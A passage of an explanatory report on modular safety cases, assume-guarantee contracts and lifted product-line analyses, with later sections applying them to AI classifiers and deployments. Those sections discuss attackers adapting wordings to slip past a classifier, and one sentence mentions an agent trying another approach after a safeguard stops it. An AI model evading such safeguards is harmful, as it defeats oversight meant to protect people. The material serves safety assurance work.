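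An engineer can choose whichever argument is more convincing when the variation is intrinsic, but extrinsic variation limits the choice to arguments that fit the product. An argument about a hardware monitor, for example, is useless for a pump that doesn't have one. Habli and Kelly therefore attach an *obligation*, drawn as an octagon, to each optional or alternative branch to state the basis for choosing it. For extrinsic variation, the obligation also refers to the relevant choice in the product's design, feature list or operating context.

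They also put placeholders inside claims. In one example, the placeholder is "moving objects", and the product line's definition permits three values: automated vehicles, people, or both. The argument is valid only for those values. If a customer wants to use the product around some other moving object, the engineers can't just insert it into the claim, because nobody has made the argument for it.

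Habli and Kelly illustrate an optional branch with thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft after landing and must not deploy by accident in flight. Every product in the line has three protections. The engine controller commands one valve closed, the controller and the airframe command another valve into its forward position, and the aircraft commands a set of locks on. Some aircraft manufacturers also require a fourth protection, an interlock on the throttle. An obligation links the interlock's branch of the argument to this design choice, so engineers include the branch only for aircraft that have the interlock.

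The overall failure rate must be no greater than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, with or without the optional interlock. The interlock may add protection, but the safety claim mustn't depend on it. This makes the thrust reverser an easy case, because the rest of the argument should still be strong enough if engineers remove the optional branch. Alternatives are harder because each product needs one of them, and engineers have to show that every permitted choice is good enough.

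### Passive and smart sensors in an aero-engine

Habli and Kelly demonstrate alternatives on a line of computer systems that control and monitor aircraft engines. The systems vary in how they connect to the aircraft, whether they have a unit for monitoring the engine's health, and whether they use passive or smart sensors to measure the temperature and pressure of the air entering the engine.

With passive sensors, the engine controller does all the signal processing and fault detection, and receives the measurements through a dedicated pipe. Smart sensors can do much of this work themselves and send their readings over the engine's databus, a digital connection. They give more reliable measurements and save piping, wiring and weight. The two designs can therefore fail in different ways, even though they measure the same two quantities.

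The safety case covers six hazards. Habli and Kelly print the argument for one of them, hazardous overspeed, in which the engine turns dangerously fast. The top claim is that the risk of overspeed is acceptable. The engineers support it with a separate module for each kind of fault that might contribute, including faults in fuel flow, speed measurement and overspeed protection. One module concerns the temperature and pressure measurements. Its main claim is that the contribution of these measurements to overspeed is acceptable, and the wording is the same whichever sensors the engine has.

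Inside that module, an obligation links the choice in the design to the context, which is either passive or smart sensors. The strategy below it is again the same for both types of sensor. The engineers argue that the system is safe enough when it reads the measurements, conditions the signals (turns them into a usable form) and transmits the values to the controller. Each of these three claims leads to a contract, and the choice of sensor affects the parts of the argument behind the contracts.

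Habli and Kelly describe the transmission contract in detail. For an engine with passive sensors, it leads to a module about the pipe, where the engineers argue from redundancy, meaning there is a backup if part of the connection fails. For an engine with smart sensors, it leads to a module about the databus, where they argue from partitioning, which keeps different streams of data from interfering with one another. Either argument can support the claim that transmission is acceptably safe, so the overspeed argument above the contract doesn't change.

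Habli and Kelly call a contract a "buffer zone" between modules. If the company later develops a third way to transmit the readings, its engineers can write a new module and add it to the contract. An assessor who knows the overspeed argument would need to examine the new module and the contract, but not the upper levels. Habli and Kelly expect this to reduce the effort of assessing each product, but don't measure the reduction.

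The potential saving is large because alternatives add up instead of multiplying. A company with ten independent on/off options could sell 1,024 configurations. If each option affects only its own part of the argument, its engineers need two branches for each option:

10 × 2 = 20

Twenty branches are manageable, but they are enough only if the options don't interact. If the optional health-monitoring unit also sent data over the databus, for example, the partitioning argument would have to cover that extra traffic, but only for engines with both smart sensors and the monitoring unit.

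Ten options form 45 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings because each option can be on or off. Engineers who suspected every pair of interacting would therefore have to consider 45 × 4, or 180, combinations, far fewer than the 1,024 configurations of all ten options. But if all ten options could affect one another at once, the engineers would again have to argue for every configuration. A contract stops a change from spreading through the text of an argument, but it doesn't prevent interference between two pieces of equipment.

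### Generating the modules automatically

Most of the work in Habli and Kelly's method is keeping the safety case consistent with the design, which is tedious to do by hand and looks suitable for software. de Oliveira, Braga and colleagues built a tool for this in *Supporting the Automated Generation of Modular Product Line Safety Cases* (2014). Engineers give the tool a feature model, a model of the system's components and a record of which features require each component. They also describe the system's hazards and how each component can fail.

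An existing program, HiP-HOPS, uses these descriptions to trace each hazard back to the failures that could cause it and work out the effects of each component's failures. It also assigns safety requirements to the components. The new tool then creates an argument module for each feature. It links a compulsory feature's module directly to the higher-level argument, marks an optional feature's module as optional, and places the modules for alternative features behind a contract. Within each module, it lays out an argument that the designers have dealt with each relevant hazard, and then with each component failure that contributes to it.

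The test case was a prototype braking system for electric vehicles. Each wheel has an electric motor that can slow the vehicle and recharge the battery, but the motor can't always supply enough braking force, for example when the battery is almost full. Electromechanical brakes provide the rest. De Oliveira and colleagues considered versions that brake all four wheels, only the front wheels or only the rear wheels. The letters below are automotive safety integrity levels, which run from A to D, the most demanding.

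| Hazard | Four-wheel braking | Front-wheel braking | Rear-wheel braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No braking on any of the four wheels | D | – | – |
| No braking at the front | – | D | – |
| No braking at the rear | C | – | D |
| Wrong amount of braking | C | D | D |

The wrong amount of braking is a hazard in every version, but its causes differ between versions and its level is lower in the four-wheel version. If an engineer copied the argument from the four-wheel version to the front-wheel version, it would target too low a level for this hazard. It would also include an argument about total brake failure on four wheels, which doesn't apply to a version that brakes only two. The tool helps because it looks up the hazards and levels recorded for each version.

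The tool produced a structure for the braking system that looked complete, with the four wheel brakes behind a single contract. But de Oliveira and colleagues tested feasibility only on a small case, and they acknowledge that the tool may be able to produce only partial arguments, which experts might have to rework substantially to make them convincing. They planned to evaluate the output with software measures such as coupling, the degree to which modules depend on one another. Such measures can show whether an argument is well organized, but not whether it is sound.

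They are less careful about earlier work, citing Fenn and colleagues as having shown that modular certification handles changes effectively. Fenn and colleagues claimed only that the modular approach was feasible, and were still developing the part of the process that handles changes.

Automation also leaves the most laborious work to people. Before the tool could assemble anything, somebody had to identify the hazards of each braking version. de Oliveira, Braga and colleagues (2018), in *Variability Management in Safety-Critical Software Product Line Engineering*, had the same difficulty with the flight controller of a small drone. Seven combinations of piloting modes, together with differences in airspace, application and drone size, gave 84 variants. Analysing them all would have been too much work, so they considered only two combinations of piloting modes and two kinds of airspace.

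Even in this small sample, the causes of hazards differed between configurations. When the drone had manual and autonomous modes and flew in controlled airspace, faults in two components could stop the pilot's commands from getting through. When it had all the piloting modes and flew in uncontrolled airspace, a third component could cause the same failure. A safety case generated from the first analysis would have omitted that component, even though it would have been neatly organised.

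### Where the method stops working

Habli and Kelly say their method suits product lines in which engineers can trace, examine and justify the effect of each variation. Aerospace and automotive products often meet this condition because their designers deliberately keep safety-critical functions simple. They write that the method is "not suitable for novel and complex applications in poorly understood domains", where variation would make an already difficult problem worse. This limit matters a great deal for AI. Habli and Kelly add that the notation is no substitute for competent engineers who understand the products.

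Modular safety cases can be useful to AI developers even though frontier AI is novel, complex and poorly understood, because some parts of an AI deployment are fairly ordinary. OpenAI's stop control and Anthropic's data-retention rule would make good shared modules, since people can assess them without understanding the inside of a neural network. A developer could also attach an obligation to its argument about vetting customers, so that the argument appears only in cases for trusted-access programmes.

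The model itself is a much worse candidate. If a developer fine-tunes the weights, an obligation can record that they have changed, but that helps only if somebody knows which claims the change affects. Fine-tuning may resemble the change in memory management in Kelly's example, which could force engineers to revise every module. A developer could still draw a contract that connects its old test results to the new weights, and the diagram would look just like the one for the aero-engine. But the developer may not know what fine-tuning has changed, whereas the engine's designers know what changes when they replace a pipe with a databus.

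## How do contracts allow separately argued parts to be combined?

Engineers use a safety case contract to record that a claim in one module meets a need in another, but whether it does is still a matter of judgement. Computer scientists use "contract" more strictly, to mean a description of a component that is precise enough for an engineer or a program to work out whether two components fit together.

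An *assume-guarantee contract* is a pair (A, G). A is what the component assumes about its surroundings, and G is what it guarantees if the surroundings comply. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) trace the idea to Floyd-Hoare logic, a method for proving that a program which starts in one condition will end in another. They want to help manufacturers that buy parts from many suppliers and discover misunderstandings only when they assemble the parts. In a 2008 survey they cite, 63% of automotive tasks in integration, testing and verification ran late. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) had already built a general model of contracts for such systems in SPEEDS, a European research project whose industrial partners reported that contracts substantially improved their requirements.

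### A power supply and a pump

Suppose a hospital pump consists of a power supply from one company and a pump unit from another. Let m be the mains voltage, v the voltage the supply delivers to the pump unit, and e the percentage error in the flow of medicine.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A₁: 110 ≤ m ≤ 250 | G₁: 11 ≤ v ≤ 13 |
| Pump unit | A₂: 10 ≤ v ≤ 14 | G₂: e ≤ 5 |

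A component *satisfies* its contract if everything it can do in surroundings that meet A also meets G. To write this in symbols, treat A and G as sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is one complete record of how m, v and e vary. If M is the set of behaviours that the component allows, it satisfies (A, G) when

M ∩ A ⊆ G

Any behaviour that is in both M and A must also be in G. If someone plugs the power supply into 300 volts, it can burn out without breaking its contract. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) states that the guarantees hold "ipso facto" when the assumptions fail. As a result, every component satisfies a contract whose assumption is never true. To rule out such contracts, Benveniste and colleagues call a contract *compatible* only if some environment can meet its assumptions.

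One contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. In symbols, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G. A new power supply that accepts 100 to 260 volts and delivers 11.5 to 12.5 has a contract that refines the old one, so the manufacturer can swap it in without consulting the maker of the pump unit. The contract of a supply with the same output that accepts only 220 to 240 volts does not refine the old one, because that supply would not work in a hospital that runs on 120 volts.

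The power supply and the pump unit also fit together, because the supply delivers 11 to 13 volts and the pump unit accepts 10 to 14. So if the mains voltage is between 110 and 250, the flow will be within 5% of the correct rate. If the supply delivered 9 to 15 volts instead, the pump might still work, but nobody could conclude that from the contracts.

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the general rule for composing contracts. It first puts each guarantee in conditional form, so that G₁ becomes "if m is between 110 and 250, then v is between 11 and 13". The contract for the whole pump is then

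G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined guarantee is that both components do what their contracts require. The combined assumption adds an extra term to A₁ ∩ A₂, covering any behaviour in which either component fails to meet its guarantee, so that the hospital doesn't have to vouch for v, a voltage inside the machine. If m is in range and both components meet their guarantees, v is between 11 and 13, so A₂ holds as well as A₁. If either component fails, the extra term applies. The combined assumption therefore holds whenever m is in range, which is all the hospital has to ensure.

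The mathematics is one of the stronger parts of this approach. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) gives a machine-checked proof that formulas like these agree with a more general definition of contracts. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) covers how software can compute a combined contract and eliminate internal variables such as v.

### Every permitted configuration at once

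A truck maker can't repeat this calculation for every vehicle it might sell. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2019), in *Constructing Product-Line Safety Cases from Contract-Based Specifications*, worked with the Swedish manufacturer Scania, whose product line has more than 40,000 on/off features. They put all the configurations into one model, a tree in which larger components contain smaller ones. Each component, assumption and guarantee has a *presence condition*, a label that identifies the configurations to which it applies. Links show which statements should fulfil which others, and these links may not form a loop.

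The system meets its top-level contract in every permitted configuration if six conditions hold:

1. Whenever one half of a contract is present, so is another half to pair with it.
2. Whenever a contract is present, so is the component that has to satisfy it.
3. Whenever a part is present, so is the larger component that contains it.
4. Whenever an assumption is present, so is something that fulfils it. The same goes for each guarantee of a component made of smaller parts.
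5. Every link is sound, meaning that the fulfilling statement really does imply the other one.
6. Every basic component (one with no smaller parts in the model) satisfies its contracts.

A program can check the conditions about presence, because they concern only the labels and the feature model. Suppose the pump unit can run from either a mains supply or a battery pack. Its assumption about voltage applies to every pump, so the program has to establish that

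P(A₂) ⇒ P(mains guarantee) or P(battery guarantee)

where P stands for a presence condition and the rules of the feature model apply. If those rules permit a pump with neither source of power, the check fails, even if nobody had noticed that such a pump was possible. The engineers never have to list the pumps.

Nešić and colleagues then use fixed rules to turn the model into a GSN argument. The top goal is that the system satisfies its contract in each configuration. Three strategies support this goal, one each for the presence conditions, the links and the basic components. Beneath them, every condition, link and basic contract has its own goal and evidence. Nešić and colleagues call this argument "complete-by-construction", since no step can be missing if the model is right. But the argument doesn't establish that the top-level guarantee makes the vehicle safe. That requires a separate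 argument, usually based on a manual review.

The method was tried on Scania's fuel gauge, which affects safety because a driver may run out of fuel in traffic if the gauge shows more than the tank holds. The engine then stops and the vehicle loses its servo-steering, which a heavily loaded truck needs. The top-level contract assumes that the ignition is on and guarantees that the gauge reading is within 7% of the actual volume. The vehicles differ in how they produce the reading. The tank has either an analogue or a digital sensor, and one control unit estimates the volume for diesel vehicles while another does so for other fuels.

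The researchers extracted the contracts and presence conditions by hand from Scania's documents and software tools. They simplified the system, considered only some of its configurations and included one version of each component. Applying the rules was then straightforward. They found most links easy to judge, because the two statements were identical or one obviously followed from the other. The hardest evidence to produce was that the basic components satisfied their contracts, since it would come mostly from tests, which can't prove that a component has no faults.

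One of their examples of an obvious match is wrong as printed. One component guarantees to transmit the estimated fuel volume every 90 milliseconds, but the assumption it should fulfil is that the estimate arrives every 60 milliseconds. This may be a misprint, but contracts are supposed to expose this kind of mismatch, and three authors missed it when they judged the pair by eye.

Nešić and colleagues also conclude that engineers can test components one at a time and skip integration tests, which check the components together. This is true only if the contracts cover every way the components affect one another. For example, if two control units overheat when placed side by side and no contract covers temperature, both can pass their own tests and the truck can still fail.

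### Does the effort depend on the number of variants?

In a later paper, *Product-line assurance cases from contract-based design*, the same researchers make the stronger claim that the effort of creating an assurance case with their method grows with the complexity of the variants, not with their number (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021).

Contracts save work in the same way as Habli and Kelly's alternative branches, because engineers verify each version of a component instead of every combination. If a truck has ten components in three versions each, and any combination is permitted, a fourth version of one component adds 19,683 possible trucks but only one more version to verify. As with the branches, the saving shrinks when components interact, so engineers have to isolate them well in the design.

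The number of variants and the complexity of the product line are also hard to separate in practice, because companies often create a new variant by adding something. A new truck that recombines existing parts needs almost no new argument, but a new sensor needs its own contract, links and tests. Checking the presence conditions takes little human effort. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case, but the checks usually run much faster than that on real product lines.

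The claim is roughly right if "complexity" includes the number of distinct parts and their interactions. Its support comes mainly from the structure of the method. The 2021 paper includes an exploratory case study at Scania that evaluated whether the method could be applied. Finding out how effort grows would require recording engineers' hours as a product line gets larger.

### Contracts that apply only in some settings

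Scania controls the design of the whole truck, but a supplier that develops a component for several manufacturers, as car-industry standards allow, doesn't know exactly where the component will be used. In *Tool-Supported Safety-Relevant Component Reuse*, Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues give such a component two types of contract. A *strong contract* has assumptions that every setting must meet, so its guarantees always apply. A *weak contract* has assumptions that only some settings meet, and its guarantees apply only in those settings.

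Their case study is a wheel loader, a vehicle with a loading arm. The supplier's component moves the arm automatically to a set position, which is fixed in this loader but can be changed by the operator in others. The loader can travel at 70 km/h, but the arm must not move above 20 km/h. A supplier might put an accurate speed signal in a strong contract, because every loader should have one, and write separate weak contracts for fixed and adjustable positions.

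No loader's arm position is both fixed and adjustable, so a program that demanded every assumption at once would reject all loaders. Sljivo and colleagues offer two remedies. Engineers can leave out the weak contracts that don't apply to the loader they are building. Alternatively, they can rewrite each weak contract (A, G) as

(true, A ⇒ G)

which assumes nothing, and guarantees only that G holds if A does. Each weak contract must still be usable in at least one permitted setting.

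A weak contract's assumption can serve the same purpose as a presence condition. Nešić and colleagues prefer to keep the two separate so that a company can change its product range without rewriting its contracts.

Sljivo (2018), in *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems*, adds that to assure a system, the buyer needs both matching contracts and evidence that the component behaves as its contract requires. The supplier should therefore provide the safety argument and evidence along with the component.

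An AI developer could use a weak contract for a safeguard that depends on where the model runs. For example, the contract might guarantee that the safeguard detects attacks spread over many requests if the platform keeps all traffic for 30 days and lets the developer examine it. This contract could apply on the developer's own service, but not when customers use OpenAI's Daybreak products through Amazon, which says nobody can access those customers' prompts.

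Engineers usually decide during design which weak contracts apply. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp proposed *conditional safety certificates* for systems that connect for the first time in use, such as a tractor and a baler from different manufacturers. Engineers analyse each machine in advance and write a certificate that ties its possible guarantees to conditions, which concern either the other machine or facts that the system can measure. When a farmer connects the two machines, software checks the conditions to determine which guarantees are available. If the conditions for automatic speed control fail, for instance, the driver might have to set the speed manually.

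Automatic checks are attractive for AI deployments because they change often. Before a model receives a tool for running code, a program could confirm that the classifier is on and is the version the developer tested. But the program can't confirm that the user is honest, and many safety arguments for AI depend on what users intend.

### A contract for an AI classifier

Suppose a developer has a classifier that screens requests to a public chatbot for help with malicious software. Its contract might read as follows, with invented numbers.

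**Assumptions**

- Every request passes through the classifier before the model answers.
- The classifier has the same version and settings as in the developer's tests.
- Harmful requests come from the same distribution, D, as the test requests.

**Guarantee**

- The classifier misses at most 1% of harmful requests. In symbols, P(classifier allows x | x is harmful) ≤ 0.01, where x is a request drawn from D.

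Much of this is ordinary engineering. Staff can inspect the routing and the version number, and the test is manageable. If the developer draws 299 harmful requests at random from D and the classifier catches them all, the developer can claim a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. A classifier with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

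The guarantee is statistical, however, which makes it harder to combine with others. Each run of the hospital pump either stays within 5% of the correct flow or doesn't. A miss rate describes many requests, and no single miss violates it. If another module assumes that no harmful request reaches the model, this guarantee can't fulfil the assumption. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, will probably get at least one through:

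1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Probabilistic contracts deal with this by replacing a yes-or-no verdict with a probability. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) is an early example of work on the subject. If one component meets its guarantee with probability at least α and another with probability at least β, then both do so with probability at least

α + β − 1

The bound holds even if the components' failures are related. For a classifier at 0.99 and a monitor at 0.95, the bound is 0.94. It weakens as components are added, falling to 0.90 for ten components at 0.99 each.

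The calculation is different if the monitor is a second line of defence, so that harm occurs only when both safeguards fail. The developer can multiply the failure rates to get 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, only if the failures are independent. But the same disguised request might fool both safeguards. Without evidence of independence, the developer can claim only that both fail at most 1% of the time, which is the same limit it could claim for the classifier alone.

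Probabilistic guarantees are less useful against attackers who adapt. Publishing the pump's tolerance doesn't change the mains voltage, but attackers change their wording when a classifier blocks them and keep whatever works. If one attacker posts a successful wording online, most harmful requests may soon use it. The classifier could then miss nearly all the harmful requests it receives while still missing only 1% of those drawn from D. This wouldn't break the contract, because the assumption about D would have failed and the guarantee would no longer apply.

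A developer could drop the assumption about D and require the guarantee to hold for any request an attacker chooses. Engineers do much the same for the pump, which has to work at any mains voltage in the permitted range. This requirement is far too strict for a fixed classifier. If a single harmful request reliably gets through, an attacker can always choose it, so the developer can't guarantee a blocking rate above zero.

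Tests with human attackers, such as Anthropic's bug bounty, are better evidence about how attackers adapt than a fixed set of requests. But over 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak doesn't give a miss rate, so it can't replace α in the formula. The developer would need a contract stating what attackers with a given level of skill and time can achieve, and a reason to believe that real attackers have no more of either.

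Another component can sometimes limit what attackers do. If the developer closes an account after three blocked requests, an attacker with an independent 1% chance per attempt succeeds from that account about 3% of the time, compared with 63% in 100 attempts. The account system's guarantee fulfils a new assumption in the classifier's contract, that each attacker gets at most three failures. That assumption is more plausible in a trusted-access programme, where the developer knows who its customers are, than on a public service, where an attacker can open another account. The two deployments could therefore use the same classifier contract, but only the trusted-access programme might meet its assumptions. Even in that programme, an attacker who already has a wording that works needs only one attempt.

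## Can one argument be checked for every variant at once?

Nešić and colleagues' method covers every permitted truck at once, but it works only for arguments built from contracts. Researchers at the University of Toronto have tried to extend the idea to any safety argument that engineers can express formally. *PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build such an argument for a whole product line. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues added a way to work out how a later change affects the argument.

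The alternative, called the brute-force method, is to write and verify a safety case for every permitted product and then merge the results.

### Lifting an analysis

*Lifting* an analysis means redefining it so that a single run gives the correct result for every product in the line. An analysis can be anything that takes a product and returns an answer, such as a test, a model checker or a search through a design.

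Take the hospital pump with an optional battery and an optional wireless link, and suppose an engineer wants a list of its alarms. The ordinary search takes the design of one pump and returns one list. The lifted search takes the design of the whole line, in which each part has a presence condition, and returns a list with labels:

| Alarm | Pumps that have it |
|---|---|
| Blocked tube | All |
| Low battery | Those with a battery |
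| Lost connection | Those with a wireless link |

For a pump with a battery and no wireless link, the engineer strikes out the last row, which leaves two alarms. She could instead have taken the design of that one pump and run the ordinary search on it. The search is a correct lift only if both routes lead to the same list for every permitted pump. In symbols,

f↑(x)|c = f(x|c)

Here f is the ordinary analysis, f↑ is the lifted one, x is the product line, c is any permitted configuration, and |c means "select configuration c". On the left, the engineer analyses the whole line and then selects the result for one product, while on the right she selects the product first and then analyses it.

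Lifting saves work because products overlap. Murphy and colleagues give the example of two models that have thousands of states each but differ in only one. An engineer can store them as a single labelled model, so a lifted analysis doesn't have to go through the shared states twice. Murphy and colleagues write that lifted analyses are generally much faster than product-by-product ones, though they report no timings of their own.

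Some tools don't quite meet the rule but are still useful. The model checker in the 2024 study reports only one counterexample (a path that breaks the safety requirement), even if several products fail in different ways. Murphy and colleagues call this a *quasi-lift*. If the checker finds no counterexample, every product has passed. If it finds one, engineers know that at least one product fails, but they still have to find out which others do.

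### Lifting an argument

An argument needs labels too, because some claims apply only to some products, such as a claim about the low-battery alarm, and others apply to every product but mean something different for each. For example, "The pump stops after an alarm" is neither true nor false until we know which pump it refers to. Murphy and colleagues therefore treat a claim about a product line as a rule that gives an ordinary claim for each configuration, and they label the rule with a presence condition.

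A program produces the safety case for one pump by selecting that pump's configuration and removing every claim whose presence condition the pump doesn't meet. A supporting claim must not cover a pump that the claim above it leaves out, because the program would never reach the supporting claim for that pump.

The family's safety case succeeds if, in every permitted configuration, the evidence is adequate for each claim it directly supports and each argument step is sound using only the claims that remain. An unsound step is easy to overlook. Suppose the claim "the pump warns staff when the mains fails" covers all pumps, but its only support is a claim about the low-battery alarm. For a pump without a battery, the program removes the supporting claim and leaves the main claim unsupported. The safety case then fails under this definition, because an empty set of claims can't support anything.

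Checking every step for every configuration by hand would bring back most of the work that lifting is meant to avoid. The researchers therefore use *templates*, which are reusable argument steps that come with a condition for when they are sound. One template shows that something is true of every member of a set S by dividing S into parts X₁ to Xₙ and arguing about each part. The step is sound if the parts cover the whole set:

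S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

The 2024 paper prints this condition backwards, but the 2025 article states it correctly. For a product line, the parts have to cover the set in every configuration. The researchers prove that if a template is sound for single products and is lifted correctly, it is also sound for the line. They checked the 2024 paper's theory with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

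Lifting changes the earlier alarm argument very little. The engineer keeps its three supporting claims and adds a fourth, that the lifted checker is a correct lift of the ordinary one. Once someone has established this claim, engineers can reuse it whenever they use the checker. Murphy and colleagues conclude that engineers who can argue for one product know enough to argue for the whole line. This is roughly true of the safety engineers, but experts in formal methods and product lines must first formalise and lift the templates and analyses.

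### Products, features and families

Researchers distinguish three strategies for analysing a product line. A *product-based* analysis examines every product, or a sample of them, one at a time. It can use existing tools, but a sample may miss a combination that fails.

A *feature-based* analysis examines each feature separately and then combines the results. Ibrahim Habli considered such a method for safety cases, with one argument module per feature. Murphy and colleagues object that engineers must then either look for every possible interaction between features, which can become a brute-force search, or accept that they may have missed some. The same difficulty limits the savings from contracts.

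A *family-based* analysis works on sets of products. A family-based model checker explores one labelled model and tracks which configurations can follow each path. If two features interact badly and the model describes both, the checker can find the problem even if nobody suspected that pair.

Lifting only specifies what the result must be, so a tool can use any of these strategies to achieve it. The Toronto group's tools for searching and checking models are family-based. The group objects that with Habli and Kelly's method, and with de Oliveira and colleagues' tool, the reasoning is still done one product at a time, even though the diagram shows the whole product line.

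### What happens after a change

Before the group lifted the writing of safety cases, it had lifted an analysis of them in *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik, 2021). The analysis is an algorithm that traces the effects of a design change through a safety case. As far as they knew, nobody had lifted a safety-case analysis before.

Shahin and colleagues use the example of a lane-management system for cars, with optional audio and visual warnings. If engineers change the software for the visual warning, the algorithm follows recorded links from the design to the safety case and flags two claims and three pieces of evidence. One of those claims and two of the pieces of evidence apply to every car in the line, but the lifted algorithm limits the recheck to cars with the visual warning. In a second example, engineers change the basic alarm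 software, which every car has, but in the part of the safety case they analyse, only cars with an audio or visual warning need rechecking.

They used Lean to prove that the lifted algorithm agrees with the original one for each product. The proof assumes that someone supplies correctly lifted versions of three smaller programs that trace dependencies. The algorithm treats a safety case as a collection of labelled items and doesn't represent why one claim supports another. Murphy and colleagues note that the original algorithm can flag items that the change didn't affect.

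Their own analysis uses the structure of the argument. It gives each claim, argument step and piece of evidence one of three marks:

- **Reuse:** it still holds after the change.
- **Recheck:** the analysis can't tell whether it holds.
- **Revise:** it no longer holds as it stands.

"Revise" is a verdict on the argument. The product may be perfectly safe, but the safety case doesn't currently show that it is.

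The program works through the argument twice. On the way down from the top claim, it replaces the old design with the new one and examines each step. If a step came from a template, the program tries to reapply the template and compares the claims the step now needs with those it already has. If an engineer wrote the step by hand, the program marks the step and everything beneath it "recheck", because a person has to decide whether the claims below are still relevant.

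On the way back up, the program marks the evidence and then each claim that depends on it. A claim gets the worst mark among its supporting claims and the argument step that connects them. From worst to best, the marks are "revise", "recheck" and "reuse". Suppose a machine with three alarms gets a fourth. The evidence for the old alarms may still be valid, but the step that combines the claims about each alarm now lacks a claim about the fourth. The program marks that step "revise", so the top claim gets the same mark.

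In a product line, an item can have different marks for different products. For example, a claim can be marked "reuse" for pumps without a battery and "recheck" for pumps with one. For each item, the program records three sets of configurations, one for each mark, and every configuration that the item covers belongs to exactly one set. When the program combines marks for a product, it ignores any supporting claim that the product doesn't have.

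### The infusion-pump study

Murphy and colleagues tried the method on a line of medical infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or other fluids to patients. They began with an existing model of a generic pump, chose five optional features and labelled the states and transitions that belonged to each. This gave a family of 20 permitted configurations. The safety claim was that the pump immediately stops giving the drug when an alarm goes off.

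The first step was a lifted query, a search that returned every alarm in the product line together with the pumps that have it. Each alarm became a claim in the argument. Some alarms were in all the pumps, but the alarm for an unsafe dose rate was only in pumps that monitor the infusion rate. The tool copied these conditions into the argument, so nobody had to work out from the design which pump needed which claim.

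They then took the dose-rate alarm and wrote its claim as a formula:

AG[dose-rate alarm] AX(¬infusing)

The formula means that whenever the alarm goes off, the pump isn't infusing in any state that can come next. The lifted model checker found no violation in any pump that monitors its rate, so one run produced evidence for all those pumps. The researchers still had to supply evidence that the formula meant the same as the claim.

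The formula is also rather weak, since it covers only the next state. A pump that paused for one step and then resumed the infusion with the alarm still sounding would satisfy it. The 2024 study used a stricter rule, under which the pump must not give a dose until somebody disables the alarm. It also examined a different family, with 36 configurations, so its results don't carry over directly.

The researchers next added an option called programmable infusion, which lets users set the rate and total volume of an infusion. If a user enters an unsafe rate, the pump raises a new alarm. Only pumps with both a display and rate monitoring could have this option. The researchers also changed the existing visual display so that patients and doctors could review past infusions. The two changes added eight states and 41 transitions to the model, and the family grew to 25 configurations.

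The regression analysis divided the pumps into three groups:

| Pumps | Mark on the top claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existing configurations without a visual display | Reuse | Their design did not change |
| Existing configurations with a visual display | Recheck | The model checker had examined the old design |
| New configurations with programmable infusion | Revise | The argument did not cover them or their new alarm |

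Murphy and colleagues don't say how many pumps are in each group. Readers can't work it out from the article either, because the published feature rules alone don't give the total of 25.

They suggest that a company could use such marks to release an update at once for products that keep their assurance and delay it for the rest. That would be valuable, but in this study the only pumps that kept their assurance were those that received no update. The other pumps are a better test of the idea. A screen that shows old infusions probably doesn't affect whether the pump stops after an alarm, but the program couldn't establish this, so it flagged the pumps for a recheck. A tool that compared the old and new designs might have cleared them. Such tools exist for some other kinds of model checking, and they can take much less computation than running the checker again.

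The analysis helped more with narrowing down the work. For pumps with a display, the engineers would need to repeat the model checking but could keep the claims about what the formula means and whether the checker is reliable. For pumps with programmable infusion, they would know that the argument lacked a claim about one alarm. In a case with hundreds of claims, that could save a lot of reading.

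As the researchers say, the study is a demonstration that the method can work. They wrote only part of a safety case and designed it themselves to show what the method could do. They verified the templates by hand, and their tool can't automatically read the lifted model checker's results as labelled data. They acknowledge that real assurance processes may be harder to formalise and would like to evaluate the method with industrial engineers. Shahin and colleagues reported in 2021 that they were working with an industrial partner, but the November 2025 article still contains no industrial trial.

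### Why the weights are a problem

The method needs a formal model of the product, with labels on the parts that vary, and analyses that can be lifted to cover every variant at once. Murphy and colleagues don't apply it to a neural network, and it is hard to see how anyone could currently apply it to the weights of a frontier model.

The pump's model has states called "alarm" and "infusing", so engineers can write a rule about them. A network's weights determine exactly how it calculates, but nobody can point to the weights that stand for "helping an attacker", and nobody has a formula for harmful help that a program could check against the weights.

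It would also be difficult to label the weights usefully. When the researchers extended the pump's display, they labelled a few new states and transitions and left the rest of the model unchanged. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a network, and even a small set of changes may affect its behaviour on unrelated requests. A developer could still store each fine-tuned version whole and label it with the deployments that use it. Murphy and colleagues allow for this kind of product line, which can hold any sort of data, but it loses the shared structure that makes lifting worthwhile, so the developer would again have to test each version separately.

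Lifting is more promising for deployments that use identical weights with different classifiers. Suppose a developer sends 10,000 fixed requests to the model without classifiers, stores the answers, and then runs every classifier on the same requests. If the classifiers only block requests, the developer can use these records to work out what a user would have received under any combination of classifiers. One run of the model covers the whole family, and the results match those of separate tests except for chance variation in the model's answers.

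This shortcut fails when a classifier's decision affects what happens next. An attacker whose first request is blocked will send a different second request, so a conversation recorded without the classifier doesn't show how it would have gone with the classifier. The same problem arises when an agent tries a different approach after a safeguard stops it. A fallback model gives its own answers, which the developer would have to collect separately.

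### What a developer could model

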